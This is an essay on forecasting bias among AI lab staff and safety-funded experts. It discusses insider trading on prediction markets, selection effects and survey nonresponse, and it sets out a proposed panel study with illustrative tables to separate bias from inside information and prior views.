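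Some of the hits were scored generously. In 2021 the report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best score on a standard test (90.88%), and it counted a hit when one reached 89.53%. It also counted a hit for predicting that over $100 million would go to "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", which work on making AI do what people intend. The evidence was Anthropic's fundraising of up to $4 billion. That prediction fails if Anthropic counts as an AI lab, as it does everywhere else in this comparison. Counting both predictions as misses lowers the hit rate from 48% to 45%.

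All 23 misses were predictions of a change that did not happen by the deadline. Five other predictions were that things would stay much the same, for example that rivals would fail to weaken Nvidia's position in AI chips. Four were hits and one was a partial hit. This could mean the investors expect too much change, but the format makes it hard to tell.

A prediction that something will pass a threshold can fail only if the threshold is too high. In 2022 the report predicted that generative audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers within a year. Two companies each later claimed more than a million users. It also predicted that a technology giant would invest more than $1 billion in an AI company, and Microsoft then invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The report counted both predictions as hits, although they may have been far too low. If the investors had given a median and a range,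 these errors would have offset some of the misses.

The investors gave no probabilities, so their measured error also depends on how likely each prediction is taken to mean the event was. If each prediction meant a 75% chance, the investors overestimated how often their predictions would come true by 27 percentage points, or by 18 with half credit for partial hits. If each meant 50%, they had almost no error. An investor may also publish a prediction because it's interesting to discuss, even if they don't think it's likely.

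### Why memorable predictions are a biased sample

Taylor found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but she pointed out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress. For this reason, a lab could look very biased even if its staff were unbiased.

Suppose a lab's 1,000 employees forecast what share of some task AI will do next year. Their forecasts average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the true share turns out to be 50%. If journalists quote only the employees who say 80% or more, they will quote about 67 people, whose forecasts average 89%. The quoted forecasts would then have an average error of +39 points, even though the average error across all employees is zero.

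The filter can work differently for each group. A lab's chief executive gets attention by predicting enormous change within months, and everyone can check the prediction by the end of the year. Critics can get attention by predicting that little will change for a long time. Taylor's list includes the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that large economic effects will take decades, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thinks human-level AI is decades away. Nobody can mark those predictions wrong yet. A table of resolved predictions will therefore contain more failures by lab leaders, even if their critics are equally biased.

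People also remember predictions for how they turned out. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors on the later scenario wrote "He got it all right" and then listed some exceptions. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, and the flood of AI-written propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

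Kokotajlo's scenario was detailed and he published it years in advance, so its success is some evidence of skill. But we know about it partly because it did well. If 1,000 people each made five independent predictions, each with a 50% chance of being right, about 31 people would get all five right by luck, and their old blog posts would be the ones to get attention. To judge how impressive one success is, we need to know how many similar scenarios failed and were forgotten.

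Early scorecards have a related problem, because the boldest claims often have the latest deadlines and can't be graded yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to run an investment fund. It leaves his prediction of human-level AI by 2027 open and marks his revenue forecast of about $100 billion a year as behind schedule, although its figures date from spring 2026 and revenue has grown since. Grading him again after 2027 could change his record completely.

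A better method is to choose the people first and then collect everything they predict. One reader of Taylor's list suggested a program that would gather every checkable prediction by about 100 prominent people in AI and grade them automatically. If someone chose those people by employer and funder, the program would collect their dull predictions as well as their famous ones. It would still miss deleted predictions, and people who knew about it might word their predictions more carefully.

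## Explanations other than bias and a study that could separate them

Suppose a researcher chooses people by employer and funder, collects all their forecasts, and finds that lab staff expect fewer AI incidents than staff paid by safety donors. One explanation is bias, meaning that the employer's or funder's interests moved people's forecasts away from what they would otherwise have said on the same evidence. But two unbiased groups can also differ, for example because they know different things or already disagreed before anyone paid them.

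### Inside information

A lab engineer who has tested an unreleased model can forecast next month's benchmark record better than an outsider. If the model is good, her high forecast will look like salesmanship until the lab releases the model.

Some employees seem to have bet using inside information. OpenAI fired one who, according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, had used confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that an analytics firm flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on OpenAI's affairs. Thirteen new accounts staked over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. OpenAI hasn't said what its former employee bet on, so these trades may not involve that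 person. Anyone who searches old trades for suspiciously good timing will also find some that were just lucky.

In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Google software engineer used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets concerned Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025, not AI, but they illustrate how information differs from bias. An Associated Press story on WCBI, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, says the engineer allegedly bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar at first, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. If so, he changed his bets to follow the data, whereas a biased forecaster would keep leaning towards the answer that suited Google. His lawyers don't deny that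 he used internal data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell’ingegnere Google*, but they argue that the trades were ordinary bets, which the financial laws in the charges don't cover.

Nobody knows how common trading on non-public information is among AI lab staff. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which identified 1,950 (about 0.1%) that may have traded on such information. That count covers every subject on the site. Seven in eight documented insider cases involved questions of the form "Will event X occur by date Y?", which is also how people usually ask about model releases.

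To distinguish information from optimism, a researcher needs questions that resolve both ways. Suppose a lab plans 20 launches and ten happen on time.

| | Ten launches on time | Ten launches late | Directional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed staff | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Optimistic staff | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.20 |
| Outsiders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Across all 20 launches, only the optimists' forecasts lean toward an on-time launch. But if the study had included only the ten launches that happened on time, the informed staff's forecasts would have been 0.40 above the outsiders' and the optimists' only 0.20 above, so the people with the best information would have looked the most biased. A real study would have this problem in a year when nearly every AI question resolves in the direction of faster progress.

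The researcher can also repeat a question after the information becomes public. If lab staff first gave a benchmark record a 70% chance and academics gave it 40%, but both groups say 75% once the lab has published its model's other test results, the original gap was probably due to a difference in information.

Company rules complicate this because they may lead the best-informed people to skip questions. OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Apple added a similar clause to its insider trading policy in October 2026, according to iLounge's *Prediction Markets Covered by Insider Trading Policy of Apple*. The clause bars bets based on confidential information but allows others. A survey's accuracy prize might count as personal gain, so a careful employee could decline to answer or give a forecast that ignores the information.

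Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says prediction markets courted people with inside information because their bets carry a useful "signal". Such bets may now be riskier for insiders. On 26 October 2026 a federal court in New York refused to dismiss charges against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that the court held that US commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, but left for trial whether these contracts count as financial instruments.

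If such prosecutions deter insiders, researchers could use them much as they used a rule change to study stock analysts. Prosecutions make it riskier to use inside information but don't change what a lab wants people to believe about AI. A platform that knew its users' employers could check whether lab staff's forecasts became less accurate afterwards. If they did, the staff had probably been using inside information, and any lean that remained would need another explanation.

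### Power over the outcome

Sometimes an employee can predict an outcome because her employer decides it. By 28 October, people had traded $6 million on when Anthropic would sell shares to the public, a date Anthropic strongly influences, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Similarly, OpenAI assigned the risk levels that respondents to the AI Digest survey had to forecast.

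Incident questions have a less obvious version of this problem. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Suppose ten serious incidents happen inside labs in a year and the labs disclose four. Lab staff, who know what their employers tend to disclose, forecast a public count of four. Staff at a safety charity forecast ten. The question resolves at four, so the lab staff have no error and the charity staff are six too high, even though ten incidents happened.

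The researcher should pair questions about the same danger. One could ask whether OpenAI will rate its next model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the other whether the model will pass a stated threshold on an outside organisation's hacking test. If lab staff give lower probabilities than other forecasters only on the rating question, they probably expect their employer to be lenient or slow. If they also give lower probabilities on the outside test, leniency can't explain that difference, and bias becomes a more plausible explanation.

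### Views that came before the job

People choose their employers partly because of what they believe. Someone who expects AI to cause disasters may apply to a safety charity, and someone who expects it to cure diseases may apply to a lab. Their forecasts would differ before either employer had paid them. The studies of stock analysts had a similar problem, since companies may have hired banks whose analysts already liked them.

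Researchers can check whether a job influences forecasts by following people who change employers. Suppose a professor forecasts 0.02 below the panel average on incident questions, then joins an AI lab. If she is still 0.02 below average a year later, the job doesn't seem to have influenced her. If she is now 0.07 below, something about the job may have changed her forecasts. Researchers can make this comparison before the questions resolve, because everyone answers the same ones and the outcome cancels when the panel average is subtracted from her forecast.

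Comparing a forecaster's predictions before and after she changes jobs can be misleading if her views changed first and led her to the new job. Several rounds of forecasts from before the move would help, because a forecaster who was already drifting away from the average before she applied probably changed jobs because of her views. The new job also brings new colleagues and information as well as a new salary, so a later change in her forecasts may not be due to the salary.

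Grant applications could provide a cleaner comparison. When a safety funder ranks 200 applicants and pays the top 50, the people ranked 45th and 55th are probably similar. Both wanted the money and had a reason to share the funder's outlook, but only one got the grant. If people just above the cut-off later forecast more incidents than those just below, the grant is a likely cause. One funding round would have only about ten people on each side, so a researcher would need to combine many rounds.

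### Who agrees to answer

Lab staff were much less willing to join LEAP than people with effective altruism ties, and the lab staff who decline may think differently from those who accept. Fear of their employers could be one reason they decline. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Answering a survey isn't the same as sharing secrets, but a worried employee might still avoid outside research.

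Suppose 40% of a lab's staff are worried and give an incident a 0.50 chance, while the other 60% give it 0.30. The average across all staff is 0.38. If worried staff are half as likely as the others to answer the survey, the measured average falls to 0.35. The lab group will then look slightly complacent even if every answer is honest.

The researcher could test whether this happens by randomly offering some invitees more money. If tripling the payment raises the response rate from 4% to 8% and the average forecast from 0.35 to 0.38, the additional respondents must have averaged about 0.41. The smaller payment would have missed people who were more worried than those who accepted it.

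A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed measuring participants' personalities to test whether the XPT's experts were unusually open to strange ideas. The commenter also suggested recruiting university staff who work on unrelated topics, who would be a better comparison group than people who fill in a quick poll because they would give up a similar amount of valuable time to take part. If these staff also gave high estimates of AI risk, willingness to join such a project could explain part of what looks like the influence of AI safety funding.

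### Expertise anyone could acquire

Forecasters' errors can differ because some public knowledge takes effort to learn. A lab engineer whose colleagues talk constantly about an AI bill might give it a 30% chance of passing, while a policy analyst who knows how few bills get through Congress might give it 5%. If the bill fails, the engineer's error is +0.30 and the analyst's is +0.05, even though neither had anything to gain by being wrong.

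Unlike inside information, this kind of knowledge can go into a briefing. The researcher could send a random half of the forecasters a page on how often similar bills have passed, then ask everyone again. If the engineers who read it drop to 8% and the other engineers stay at 30%, the original gap came mostly from ignorance. A bias towards what an employer wants should be harder to remove with a page of statistics, and a very biased person might find reasons to dismiss it.

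The forecasters' written reasons are also evidence. LEAP's experts wrote an average of 92 words to explain each forecast, according to Murphy and colleagues. Readers who don't know the forecasters' employers could list the facts each forecaster cites. If lab staff and safety staff cite the same facts but give different numbers, differences in knowledge are less likely to explain the gap.

### What people are willing to say in public

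A forecaster may publish a biased estimate without holding a biased belief. A lab employee may lower her published estimate of the chance of a serious accident because her manager will read it, and a campaigner may raise hers to get attention, as some business economists seem to do with growth forecasts. This can still mislead a policymaker, but it is easier to fix than a biased belief, since a private survey might be enough to get an honest answer.

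The XPT and LEAP can't measure whether forecasters answer differently when they publish under their own names, because neither randomly required some forecasters to do so. One XPT participant recalled knowing teammates mostly by anonymous usernames, and LEAP collects its answers privately.

Pseudonyms also give only limited protection. Polymarket's users can trade under invented names, but anyone can trace the transactions, and the FBI followed the Google engineer's cryptocurrency payments. Lab employees who think their employer could identify them may be as cautious under a pseudonym as under their own names.

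### Who chooses the questions

Even if every forecaster is unbiased, the organisers might be biased, and they have funders too. The XPT's report acknowledges support from the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. Elon Musk founded the AI lab xAI the year after the tournament. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy and an individual, Craig Falls.

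The choice of questions affects which group looks more accurate. Suppose there are 100 reasonable questions about AI, and progress will beat the panel's expectations on 50 and fall short on 50. If the organisers pick 30 of the first kind and 10 of the second, the group with the higher forecasts will usually look more accurate. The organisers could create this imbalance without knowing the outcomes, just by finding fast-moving areas more interesting, as people who worry about AI or invest in it probably do.

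Organisers also choose what background information to show. LEAP told its forecasters that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the figure forecasters were shown, but only about four times the revised one. Forecasters who started from 2% and multiplied may have ended up too low, whoever employed them. LEAP seems to have acted honestly on data that later changed, but the case shows how much an organiser could influence answers without changing the scoring.

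Defenders of these projects can reply that the organisers set the criteria in advance and pay for accuracy. Once the criteria are public, a funder can't change an inconvenient "no" to a "yes". The prizes also give forecasters a reason to ignore what the funder would like to hear. LEAP's authors also don't all share the outlook of safety donors. One of them, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that large economic effects will take decades.

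This is a good reply to the charge that funders can buy a result on a particular question. It doesn't address how organisers decide which subjects to include, whom to invite, and which results to put in the headline. An accuracy prize rewards people for answering the chosen questions well, even if the list of questions is one-sided.

A fairer procedure would be to let labs, safety groups and academics each nominate the same number of questions, then draw from each list at random. The researcher could report scores separately for each group's questions. If lab staff did better only on questions that labs had nominated, readers should doubt that the staff's overall score measured general skill.

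### A study that could separate these explanations

No single check deals with every explanation, but one panel could combine most of them. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **Recruit by employer and funder.** The researcher invites people from labs, safety-funded organisations and universities without asking what they think about AI. The target is 100 people per group. At the response rate LEAP got from industry, 100 lab employees would take nearly 2,900 invitations, so the researcher should offer some invitees more money and see who joins because of it.

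2. **Record affiliations at every forecast.** Before each survey, participants confirm their employer, main source of salary, grants and lab shares. A university office that has no other part in the study keeps the names separate from the answers.

3. **Choose balanced questions.** The panel gets 240 questions over four years, with 60 each on capabilities, incidents, policy and subjects unrelated to AI. The control questions could cover air accidents, earthquakes and outbreaks of disease, where neither labs nor AI safety donors have much at stake. The three groups nominate the AI questions, and a random draw selects them.

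4. **Keep lab-controlled outcomes apart.** A further 60 questions ask about decisions by five labs, with 12 questions on each. Staff at each lab answer questions about their own employer and its rivals. The researcher aims for events that seem about equally likely to happen or not, since a useful test of inside information needs both results.

5. **Register the predictions.** Before the first survey, the researcher publishes the valence of each question, the expected direction of each group's errors and the main comparison. New questions get their labels before anyone forecasts them.

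6. **Assign names at random.** For each participant, a random half of the questions require a forecast published at once with the person's name and employer. The other half are anonymous, and participants know which is which before answering. People must agree to both conditions when they join, which will unfortunately put off some of the most cautious lab staff.

7. **Ask again.** Everyone answers within the same two weeks. Some questions return after a random half of the panel has read a factual briefing, or after a lab has published information that its staff already had.

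8. **Follow people who change jobs.** Participants stay in the panel when they move, and the researcher compares their forecasts before and after.

9. **Have outsiders settle the outcomes.** The people who resolve the questions don't know how any group answered, and they don't depend on a lab or a safety donor for their pay.

Randomly assigning forecasts to be named or anonymous needs less data than most of the other comparisons, and the results could be analyzed before any question resolved. If the difference between a person's named and anonymous forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.10 across people, a study with 100 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that publicity changes the gap between lab and safety-funded staff by about 0.04.

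Studying job changes takes longer. If 5% of the 300 participants switched between groups each year, there would be about 60 switches in four years, perhaps 40 of them into or out of a lab. The researcher can combine people who join a lab with people who leave one by reversing the sign of the change in lean for those who leave. If individual changes in lean had a standard deviation of 0.10, about 31 switches would be enough to detect an average shift of 0.05.

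With this study, it would be much harder to show which group was nearer the truth than to explain why the groups disagree. With 15 capability questions a year and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, each year would count as about nine independent questions. Four years would provide about 35 if the years were independent, fewer than the 47 needed in the earlier example to detect a directional error of 0.20.

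### Which results would favour which explanation

The next table shows invented results. Each figure in the first five rows is the lab staff's average forecast minus that of safety-funded staff. "Yes" always means more harm. The last row compares people's forecasts with their own earlier ones.

| | Bias | Inside information | Selection by earlier views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide incidents, named forecasts | −0.14 | 0 | −0.10 |
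| Industry-wide incidents, anonymous forecasts | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Incidents at the lab employee's own company that resolve "yes" | −0.15 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Incidents at the lab employee's own company that resolve "no" | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Accidents and disasters unrelated to AI | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Change in incident forecasts after moving from a university to a lab | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

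In the bias column, lab staff forecast less harm than safety staff whatever the outcome, and slightly less still when their names are on the forecast. The gap is slightly larger for questions about their own company, where an incident would hurt them most. In the information column, lab staff know which incidents are coming at their own company, so their forecasts are far higher than the safety staff's when the answer is "yes" and far lower when it is "no". This knowledge doesn't help them forecast incidents in the rest of the industry.

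Bias and selection are harder to distinguish, because both produce a steady gap on AI incidents. The −0.04 on unrelated disasters would suggest that generally pessimistic people are more likely to work for safety charities. But if people choose jobs based only on their views on AI, the disasters row would be zero in both columns. The last row matters more, because selection predicts no change when someone starts a new job.

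Real results would probably show a mix of these patterns. A lab could attract optimists, give them useful information and make them reluctant to predict accidents in public. The researcher would then estimate how much each explanation contributes, and the smaller contributions could easily be indistinguishable from noise.

A shift in someone's forecasts after a job change also doesn't show that money caused it. New lab employees have different colleagues and read different internal reports, which could also change their forecasts. Professors who receive lab grants could help separate these explanations, because they get money from a lab but keep their old colleagues and usually their old offices. If their incident forecasts fell after the grants began, and those of similar applicants who were turned down did not, it would be much harder to attribute the drop to new colleagues.
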